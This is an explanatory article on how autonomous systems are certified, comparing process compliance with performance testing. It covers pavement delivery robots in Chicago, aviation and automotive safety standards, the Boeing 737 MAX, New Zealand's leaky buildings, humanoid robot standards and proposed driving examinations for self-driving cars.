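# Certifying autonomous systems for deployment: performance testing and rule compliance

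## What does certifying an autonomous system mean?

Certification is a formal decision that a product, person or organisation meets the conditions for doing a particular job. Airliners, pacemakers and pilots all go through it. An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that makes decisions and acts on them without human supervision, such as a driverless car, a meal-delivery robot or a software agent that places a company's orders. Certifying one means deciding, before it works unsupervised, that the evidence shows well enough that it meets the conditions for its job.

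Some of that evidence concerns whether rules were followed, either by the developer in meeting written standards or by the machine in obeying the law where it works. The rest concerns performance, meaning how well the machine did its job in a test or over months of real use. Engineers, lawyers and officials disagree about how much weight each kind deserves. They also misunderstand one another because "compliance" and "performance" each have two meanings.

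### Who certifies

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, describe certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, meaning the rules, policies and laws set by a recognised authority. Standards, usually written by a panel of experts, give guidance on how to prove compliance. Fisher and colleagues add that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. A certificate shows that a body with the authority to judge the evidence accepted it, so how far the certificate assures safety depends on the quality of that evidence.

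That definition leaves out much of actual practice, since makers often certify their own products. Under type approval, the European system for cars, a public authority examines a model before sale, and the maker must then build every copy to match. UN Regulation 185, the international rule for automated driving systems, follows this approach. American carmakers use self-certification, in which the maker declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, checks afterwards and can order a recall. While a doubt about a car remains unresolved, type approval keeps it from being sold, whereas under self-certification the regulator has to build its case with the cars already on the road.

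A licence goes to a person or a company, and the holder can lose it through bad conduct. Cities have used licences for delivery robots. Chicago's council created a pilot programme in which each company needs a two-year permit and may run its robots only inside set zones, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). The permit belongs to the company, whatever model of robot it uses.

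### The vehicle and its driver

With older machines, one regulator could approve the machine and another could license its operator, who supplied the judgement. Fisher and colleagues describe how this division gradually broke down as people handed more control to machines. Someone using a hammer controls it fully and knows the rules about using it. The driver of a modern car has handed over some control but still decides whether to stop at a red light. The owner of a self-driving car has also handed over the duty to follow traffic rules.

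London and Danks (2018) argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car would need approval both as a vehicle and as a driver. A vehicle standard specifies test conditions and an acceptable result: from this speed, on this surface, the car must stop within so many metres. In a driving test, the examiner checks some knowledge of the rules and a short drive, then trusts that a person who passes can also cope with snow, roadworks and a child running after a ball. That trust rests on long experience of human beings, so the same short drive does not justify it for software. Some researchers would give machines their own driving test.

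Vehicle standards also assumed that a human driver would judge the situation. A standard for cruise control can be simple because the driver decides whether the road suits a steady speed. An autonomous vehicle has to recognise the situation itself and choose behaviour that fits it. London and Danks conclude that regulators lack the known setting that an ordinary performance standard presupposes, and they doubt that anyone could write such a standard for the skill of recognising settings.

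They acknowledge that the conclusion applies only to the extent that vehicles leave well-defined settings. They imagine a delivery truck that runs on controlled roads between an airport and a few depots, and then one with the same hardware and software that delivers to any address in a city. They count these as two "ensembles", meaning the equipment together with the assumptions about where it will run, and would evaluate the second afresh. Their proposed process is modeled on drug regulation. Developers would begin with simulation and closed-course trials, move to closely watched use in real settings, and then run trials that measure reliability, with monitoring throughout.

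### Two kinds of compliance, two kinds of performance

A pavement delivery robot is a wheeled box, roughly the size of a picnic cooler, that carries food from a restaurant to a nearby door. It is simple enough to illustrate all four meanings of certifying.

Process compliance means that the developer or operator followed written standards and procedures in designing, building, checking or running the system. ISO 31101, a standard from the international standards body ISO (2023), sets requirements for the safety management system of a company whose service robots work among untrained people, for instance delivering food in a restaurant. A safety management system is the organisation's audited set of procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risk. ISO warns that the document is "not intended to be used as a product safety standard", so a company could meet every requirement without anyone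 having tested, for example, whether its robot can handle a kerb.

Behavioural compliance means that the machine itself obeys the rules of its setting. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) limits robots to 5 miles per hour on pavements and crosswalks, forbids them to park there, and bars them from waiting at places such as kerb ramps, street corners and bus stops. IoT World Today's *Mobile Sidewalk Robots Approved in South Korea* reports that South Korean police expect robots to follow traffic law as pedestrians do, and make the people who run them responsible for safe operation.

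A performance test is a trial in which the finished system does its task and an examiner judges what it does. South Korea requires one before a robot may use the pavement. Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* describes a test of 16 items, including speed control, emergency stop, obstacle detection and crossing the road, all of which the robot must pass. A robot that passes gains the legal status of a pedestrian. One of the 16 items is staying within permitted zones, so the examiner also collects evidence of behavioural compliance, and the two kinds of evidence overlap more than the debate about them suggests.

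An operating record is a count of harms, near misses and rule breaches during real use. Chicago has about 100 delivery robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, and in March 2026 one from each company crashed into a glass bus shelter within two days. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors on its robot had failed at once. Coco's Carl Hansen blamed dull light, which made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter. Hansen also said that Coco's robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries with no earlier incident of this kind. Years before, London and Danks had objected to this kind of evidence because a mileage total doesn't show which situations the machine met, though they grant that so many miles must include some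 variety.

The crashes also show how the four kinds of evidence inform one another. A test of obstacle detection exposes this weakness only if the examiner thinks to put a clean pane of glass in the robot's path. After crashes in the operating record revealed it, Serve changed its robots' behaviour, updating the software so that they slow down near bus shelters. Coco changed its procedures, telling its remote operators never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks.

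### What a regulator can command

Scholars of regulation have studied the same choice for decades, mostly with factories in mind. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Technology-based rules target the firm's actions and specify equipment or steps. Performance-based rules target the output and require a result, but let the firm choose the method. Management-based rules target the planning stage and require the firm to analyse its own hazards and write procedures for controlling them.

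Food safety is their clearest case of the last kind. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it could control them, set its own limit at each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. Inspectors could review the plan and records and take their own samples.

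According to Coglianese and Lazer, the government can regulate by performance if it can measure results easily, and it can prescribe the technology if firms are much alike and their technology is stable. They find the strongest case for management-based rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ. Makers of autonomous systems seem to fit this description, because their designs vary, their software changes often, and serious accidents are too rare to count quickly. But the article stresses that the benefit of such rules is only potential, because a firm may plan badly or ignore its plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, required firms to write reduction plans but not to carry them out.

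The usual terms for these choices are loaded and ambiguous. In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, tried to replace them. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* notes that "prescriptive" tends to be used as criticism and "performance-based" as praise, and that professionals use "performance-based" for two different kinds of rule. Some mean a rule that sets a measurable result, while others mean a rule that requires a management system, even though such a rule prescribes in detail how a firm must run itself. The committee instead classified rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they address one narrow cause of harm ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). The table applies this scheme to delivery robots.

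| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Fit front and rear lights that are always on | Pass a test of obstacle detection |
| Broad | Run a safety management system | Pay for the injuries that the robots cause |

Each cell has a known weakness. An inspector can check lights in seconds, but lights are only distantly related to the harm people worry about, and the rule doesn't allow a better alternative. Narrow ends give the firm more freedom but can be expensive to verify. To judge a management system, the regulator needs experts that it may not have. Liability addresses the harm directly but only after it happens, and firms may discount it because they expect no accident or because bankruptcy would limit what they pay.

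Autonomy complicates the scheme in one respect, because the same rule can command a means or a result depending on whom it addresses. A human driver who is told to keep below 5 miles per hour only has to ease off, so for the driver the rule commands a means. For a robot's maker, it sets a result that the product must achieve, even on slopes and with worn brakes, and the maker needs evidence that it does. Much of the work of certifying autonomous systems is turning rules for drivers into testable properties of machines.

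### The limits of an approval, and the argument for it

An operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. It is unusually easy to see in the case of Hyundai's MobED Pro, a transport robot certified in Korea in June 2026. *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports that Hyundai applied without the road-crossing tests, so the robot may not use crosswalks. Its remote control has a short range, so an operator must keep the robot in sight. It may climb slopes of up to 10 degrees, at no more than 5.86 km/h. These limits restrict it to factories, campuses and parks. Rules also differ from place to place. The robot's registered maximum weight of 132.5 kg is about three times what the Los Angeles rules of 2021 allow.

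A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, analyses or records, so that a critic can challenge any part of the argument. Kashani says that when one sensor in Serve's design fails, the others usually catch the failure, which is the start of such an argument. A competent reviewer would question whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose that each of three sensors misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion. But if clean glass defeats all three, the true rate is how often the robot meets clean glass.

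In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety data after deployment. Los Angeles requires operators to report the duration, distance and route of every delivery, and any collisions. Its transport department can revise the speed limit in response to injuries. Chicago added a category for robots to its 311 line, which residents use to complain to the city.

### Acceptable risk

Whoever approves an autonomous system has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for whom, and compared with what, because no amount of evidence can show that a machine is completely safe.

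All of that is in dispute in Chicago. The city set out in 2022 to learn whether robots could work safely without inconveniencing other people on the pavement, which is a stricter test than avoiding injury. At the end of August 2026, several Coco robots changed route at the same moment and blocked a pavement. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) covered this as a curiosity, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back from a cluster of robots that a runner could step round. Residents had already petitioned the city to pause the programme until it published its findings on safety and disability access. By December 2025 the petition had more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 people had sent in incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Because people chose whether to complain,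 these reports cannot establish a rate of harm, but they do show which people believe the robots are harming them.

Kashani defends the robots by arguing that each robot trip replaces a car trip. If that is right, they should be compared with delivery drivers in traffic, and a slow robot is probably less dangerous. That comparison no longer applies if the meal would otherwise have come by bicycle, or if nobody would have ordered it. The robots also move risk from the road to the pavement, where it falls on people who may never have ordered anything. A critic quoted in Government Technology asked what the city's residents gain. Chicago's council will have to consider that question, because the pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

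## What does following written standards prove?

A regulator who wants evidence of safety before a machine has hurt anyone can ask how its developer built it. The aircraft and car industries have lengthy standards for answering that question. The people who wrote them assumed that developers would write down in advance what software should do and that a trained human would usually be at the controls when it failed, but both assumptions are harder to rely on with autonomous systems.

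### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard for software on airliners. RTCA, an American industry body, published it in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software meets aviation law. Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and grade the worst result of each one failing. That grade determines a criticality level from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

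| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people aboard | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a marked increase in the crew's workload | 62 | Every statement |
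| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program controls when pilots can reverse the engines' thrust, which shortens a landing but could be fatal in the air. The high-level requirement is that thrust reverses only on the ground. Engineers refine this into conditions a programmer can implement: the wheels must bear weight, and either the wheels must be spinning or the radio altimeter must read below ten feet. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The developer must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and remove or justify any code that has none.

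Testers write their tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the program ran, a measure called structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test is missing, nobody wrote down a requirement, or the code has no purpose. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three conditions above can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough. In the first test, the wheels bear weight and are spinning, the altimeter reading is high, and thrust must reverse. The second test removes the weight, and the third restores it but stops the wheels. Thrust must not reverse in either case. The fourth test is the same as the third but with a low altimeter reading, and thrust must reverse. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests can be enough.

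People other than the author have to check much of this work. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require that independence.

### Road vehicles

ISO published the car industry's counterpart, ISO 26262, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. The developer scores each malfunction in a driving situation for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid harm). Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed gets the top score on all three scales, which puts it at level D, the strictest of four. If it scored one step lower on any one scale, it would be at level C.

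The developer derives a safety goal from the hazard, in this case that the car must not steer without a command, and breaks the goal into requirements for hardware and software. Testing then moves from components to the assembled system to the whole vehicle. At level D, random hardware faults should cause a violation of the goal less than once in 100 million hours. The developer gathers the evidence into a safety case, a document that some vehicle laws now also require.

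ISO 26262 treats a hazard as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and this rating lowers the safety requirements for the equipment. A driverless car has no driver, so its maker can base a controllability rating only on what passengers or other people on the road might do.

A car can also cause harm when every part is working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification or by the limits of a sensor or algorithm. Dull light on glass, which Coco blamed for its bus shelter crash, is a hazard of this kind, although ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles. The developer looks for conditions that trigger such hazards, tests the system against them, and then improves the design or narrows the operational design domain. The developer must also use simulation and driving on real roads to search for dangerous situations nobody has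 thought of, until the remaining risk is acceptable. No document can list those situations in advance, so here the process standard depends on performance tests.

### The case for process evidence

The best argument for these standards is that they can catch design errors that no practical test would reveal. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the thrust requirement may ask what happens if a damaged switch signals weight on the wheels while the aircraft is still descending, eight feet above the ground. A flight test would reveal the same error only if the switch failed at that height. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that a design meets the target.

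Auditors can also examine requirements, reviews and test results before anyone is exposed to the machine. The files record who accepted each decision, so if a requirement turns out to be wrong, an investigator can find who approved it and on what grounds. This gives the people who approve requirements a reason to take care.

There is much less evidence that following a process predicts reliability than the standards' authority suggests. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers may not derive one from a Level A rating. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but they also have duplicate systems, trained crews, licensed mechanics and independent accident investigators. Nobody builds the same airliner with and without the standard to separate its effect from that of the other safeguards.

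The hazard plans of American meat plants offer some evidence. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, explains that for E. coli, inspectors mainly check that a plant carries out its tests and cannot enforce the criteria for the results. At one ConAgra beef plant, problems recurred from January 2001 until summer 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak. This is a single case, and the inspectors had failed to act on repeated warnings, but it shows that a plant can have a plan, and staff can monitor it, while the product remains dangerous.

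Some of the tools used in these processes are also less reliable than they look. Engineers often rank possible failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoid robots at the company Figure AI, notes that a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial one that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Kolhar adds that experienced engineers use their judgement to correct for this, but that doing so is harder when a neural network's failures depend on context.

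### Behaviour that nobody specified

Neural networks pose a deeper problem for standards built on traceability. A programmer who writes the thrust rule can point to the requirement behind each line, but when a developer trains a network to recognise pedestrians, an algorithm uses examples to adjust millions of numbers, none of which has its own requirement. Nobody can write a complete requirement for the whole network either, because that would mean defining in words every pattern of pixels that shows a pedestrian.

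Structural coverage also loses its value for neural networks, because the code that runs a network consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions, repeated. One photograph may exercise nearly all of it, so a developer could report full statement coverage while learning almost nothing about whether the network detects a child in a dark coat. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, cite a review of neural networks in critical systems which found that traditional checks on safety-critical code are insufficient for such networks. Fisher and colleagues note that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty, though they do set out properties that a system should have.

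Developers can respond by limiting which parts of a system use machine learning. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe this choice as a compromise. Systems that reason with explicit rules tend to be easier to verify, while learned ones handle larger problems. Their example of the cautious choice is DAISY, an experimental system for sorting patients in an emergency department. It applies rules that clinicians wrote, so a doctor can examine why it suggested a diagnosis. The doctor makes the final decision.

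Another response is to write requirements for the machine's behaviour and check them while it runs. Farrell and colleagues report a project in which researchers wrote 20 requirements for the existing software of a spacecraft arm that grasps debris. The requirements covered matters such as choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and limiting force. The researchers translated them into a precise language, proved some properties mathematically, and built monitors to detect violations during operation. The monitors caught faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

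Monitors work well for properties that a separate sensor can measure, such as force. They help less with perception, because a monitor would itself have to recognise pedestrians to reliably tell when the network had missed one. For perception, the developer needs evidence from performance tests on data that the network has not seen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a false assumption can pass through a careful process even when engineers specify the software in full. Two of these airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had certified the software involved.

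The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. It moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down whenever either of the aircraft's two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

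As the process required, Boeing asked what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a procedure they knew from memory. According to the NTSB, these assumptions were consistent with federal rules and with FAA guidance that manufacturers should assume immediate action by the pilot.

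Boeing also tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS. In the real aircraft, the same reading also made the captain's column shake to warn of a stall and brought up alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, the crews on the accident flights faced several problems at once and did not know that they had a common cause.

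On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, and the pilots worked through three checklists, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was already out of balance. The motor seems to have been on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time.

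The error mattered because a hazard's rating determines the requirements for equipment, procedures and training. Under FAA guidance, a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, so a higher rating would have raised doubts about relying on one sensor. Once the hazard was rated "major", Boeing's engineers could show full compliance with the requirements for that rating, and each later check started from the same mistake. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that MCAS deviated from its specification.

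Both critics of paperwork and people who distrust tests can cite this case, since the simulator sessions were performance tests and they missed the problem too. They tested the assumption in a scenario that made it likely to hold. The NTSB mostly recommended improvements to the process, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In an NTSB statement, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a "gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

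Developers may still make this kind of assumption when a machine has no pilot on board. They may count on a remote operator to notice trouble and step in, but the operator can also cause the trouble, as in Coco's crash.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

If detailed procedures can carry an error so far, a regulator might prefer to require results instead. New Zealand took this approach to buildings. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, a performance-based building code replaced prescriptive rules on 1 January 1993, and the government hoped it would lead to more innovation and efficiency. Builders could use a published solution or any other method that achieved the results the code specified. Owners could choose the local council or a private firm to certify the work.

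From the mid-1990s, water leaked into new homes in New Zealand and could not drain out. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, lists the causes: flat roofs, narrow eaves, poor seals around windows, walls with no gap for drainage, and a 1995 change that allowed untreated pine frames, which rot. In one complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, a home that might have sold for NZ$850,000 sold for about NZ$420,000 after the owners learned of the damage. Estimates of the national cost range from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

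The code required a result that nobody could readily check. May reports that an official inquiry found too little detail in the code's requirements on moisture from outside, no approved methods for weathertightness, and a poor system for judging products such as wall cladding. A testable rule might have specified a sample of wall, a rate of spray, an air pressure and how many hours the wall had to go without leaking. Without such a rule, council inspectors and private certifiers had to judge unfamiliar walls for themselves, and the law did not specify inspections during construction. Many private certifiers were poorly trained. Standards fell because developers could build where the council was lenient or choose a certifier.

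The trade magazine Building Today defends the code by arguing that no leaky building complied with it. In one sense that must be true, since a wall that lets in damaging water has not achieved the result the code requires. But a family needs to know whether the wall will leak before they buy the house, so a certificate is of little use to them if only a building's failure can prove that it broke the code.

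*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people treat New Zealand's leaky buildings as the classic case of how not to regulate by performance. May is more careful about the cause, since similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver's authorities suspended the use of the cladding until new requirements were ready, and American code writers revised their rules. In New Zealand the problem grew into a crisis, which May blames on weak accountability, because the government had wanted a smaller role and trusted the market to correct bad building. This comparison is persuasive, though it can't show how New Zealand would have fared under its old rules. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the country adopted a more conservative regime in 2004 that was still performance-based.

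### Robots in the workplace

Industrial robots have long had detailed rules, and ISO revised the main standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, including its stopping functions and the reliability of its safety controls. Part 2 covers the finished installation, because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper is dangerous with a blade. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, describe ISO's robot standards as covering collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement but not judgement. Their example is a care home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot should recognise that it has no authority to provide it and call a nurse, but force limits don't test whether it would. This gap is real, although Eide and Holt are promoting their own certification scheme to fill it.

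A robot that shares space with people can either keep its distance or move gently enough that contact does no serious harm. Distance is easy to turn into a testable property. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a worker against limits that researchers derived from standards for collaborative robots.

For contact, an ISO specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards* reports that ISO has since integrated it into Part 2 of the 2025 standard. The specification allows 65 newtons against the face and 140 against the chest when a robot presses or traps someone, and twice the chest figure for a brief blow. To turn force into speed, it treats the body part as a spring. The energy of the impact,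 ½μv², must not exceed the energy that the spring stores at the force limit, F²/2k, so the highest allowed speed is

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of robot and person. For a blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's mass counts as 40 kg. If the arm's effective mass is 15 kg, μ is about 10.9 kg and the limit is about 0.54 metres per second, well below walking pace.

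A humanoid robot can be dangerous when it is stopped, but these rules are based on the assumption that stopping makes a machine safe. When power to a factory arm is cut, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs constant active control to stay upright, so the same emergency stop may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. If a rigid pole of length L = 1.7 metres topples from upright, its tip hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second. A robot would fall differently because its joints would fold, but a speed limit for an arm doesn't protect people from the whole machine falling.

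BSI, the British standards body, has explained why no published standard fits humanoid robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that must actively balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial settings. Engineers are trying partial remedies. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces the distance the robot can fall, but somebody still has to decide how quickly it must kneel and whether it may do so while carrying a load.

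ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Part 2 will cover installation. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Kolhar dates its publication to May 2025, but only a working draft existed then. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would end in mid-2028.

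Humanoid robots are already on sale, and Kolhar notes that anyone can buy one for $14,000 with no safety certification. Until standards arrive, companies that use two-legged robots must themselves bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. China had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, and its government wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 units by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry that reported the 400 models also proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028. In December it opened a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The consultation concerns whether to start these projects, so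 binding limits are still some way off.

In Europe, the law will come before the standard. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its corrected text, applies from 20 January 2027. The maker must assess the risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements, compile a technical file and declare that the machine conforms. The maker can do this alone for most machinery, but must involve an independent body if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network whose training ends before sale. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and record data on its safety decisions.

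If a maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European one that the EU has officially listed for the purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to DIN, the German standards institute, European standards bodies opened a project on 9 January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1. Its Serbian counterpart, ISS (2026), links the project to the Machinery Regulation. While that text is unfinished, the maker of a humanoid robot has to argue from the law's general requirements. One is that a power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the maker will have to show what its robot does when the power fails and someone is standing beside it.

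## Can a machine be licensed by examination?

A driving examiner watches a learner drive for about half an hour, without knowing how the learner's brain works, and the state accepts the examiner's verdict. Testing a machine this way would avoid the problem that neural networks create for written standards, because an examiner who only watches a car doesn't need to trace every number in its software to a requirement. Researchers have proposed such examinations since at least 2015, and engineers in Michigan, Munich and Berlin have tried versions of them.

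Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar licensing routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. This claim is about public trust and could be true even if every dangerous car passed the exam.

*Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an article in The Hill by University of Michigan engineers Henry Liu and Greg McGuire, cites a survey by the motoring club AAA in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one. An examination deserves the public's trust only if unsafe machines fail it, but a company can stage something that looks like an examination and isn't a real test. The motoring journalist Goreham describes how Hyundai announced that its Ioniq 5 robotaxi had passed a "Simulated Driver's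 License Test" in Nevada and issued it a mock licence. Goreham compared the Massachusetts licensing standards with what a robotaxi can do and concluded that no robotaxi could pass.

### Early proposals

Driving tests for people mostly check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and the physical skill of driving. According to *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015), Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, also at the University of Michigan, argued in 2015 that machines should face a licensing test too. They reasoned that performance on the road will vary between machines, as it does between people, because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers. They also listed weaknesses that a test might expose, such as failing to recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line.

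They doubted, however, that machines should get graduated licences, which let young drivers take on harder conditions as they gain experience. A teenager who drives all summer becomes somewhat better prepared for winter, but a car that lacks the sensors or software for snow will still lack them after a million miles in sunshine. Fortune (2015) added that machine learning could change this, and developers now retrain their networks on data from whole fleets. Even so, the retrained software is in effect a new candidate for a licence, and it may have lost a skill the old version had.

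Some military systems keep adapting during use, which makes them harder to license. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, proposed "evidence-based licensure" for them, in which the evidence gathered so far determines what a system may do unsupervised. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has studied how to adapt human licensing examinations for machines. A pilot must pass a medical exam, a knowledge test and a flight with an examiner. Cummings distinguishes skills and rules, which machines can often handle, from the knowledge and expertise that people use when a situation is uncertain. An examination that covers only skills and rules would miss the abilities that machines are most likely to lack.

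Pilots, ships' officers and commercial drivers qualify in stages. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) recommends a similar series of approvals for autonomous vehicles, with objective criteria, simulation, road tests and outside review.

### The Michigan test

Liu has developed the most detailed examination so far. He directs Mcity, a mock town in Ann Arbor where companies and the government test self-driving vehicles. In October 2024 he called for a national driver's test that would check, for instance, whether a car can turn left without a green arrow and notice a small pedestrian crossing the road (Krisher, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, 2024). Mcity already had a two-part test, which it began applying in 2023 to a shuttle planned for Detroit, using a real vehicle among computer-simulated people and traffic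 (Michigan Engineering, *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity*, 2023).

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both parts work. The first, the Driver Licensing Test, puts the vehicle through 14 common scenarios at several levels of difficulty. In one scenario another car cuts in, and the researchers describe each case by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. Ignoring reaction time, a car closing at v metres per second on a gap of d metres must brake at v²/(2d) metres per second squared to avoid a collision. For a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a gap of 10 metres, that is 3.2 metres per second squared.

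Liu and colleagues compared the braking required in each test case with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 real cut-ins. High-risk cases require harder braking than 99% of those drivers used, but the researchers excluded cases that required more than any driver had managed. The vehicle attempts each case three times, and a collision in any attempt fails the case, its scenario and the whole test.

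The researchers first tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed six of the 14 scenarios and failed 224 of 723 cases. The researchers acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Autoware turns left at a junction | 53 | 0 |
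| Autoware goes straight while another vehicle turns left | 57 | 21 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another vehicle joins while Autoware is on the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into Autoware's lane | 51 | 51 |

Autoware mostly coped when it had to give way and crashed when another road user should have given way, although it also failed 11 of 37 cases in which it was turning right itself. An examiner who checked only whether the car obeyed the rules of priority would therefore have greatly overrated it.

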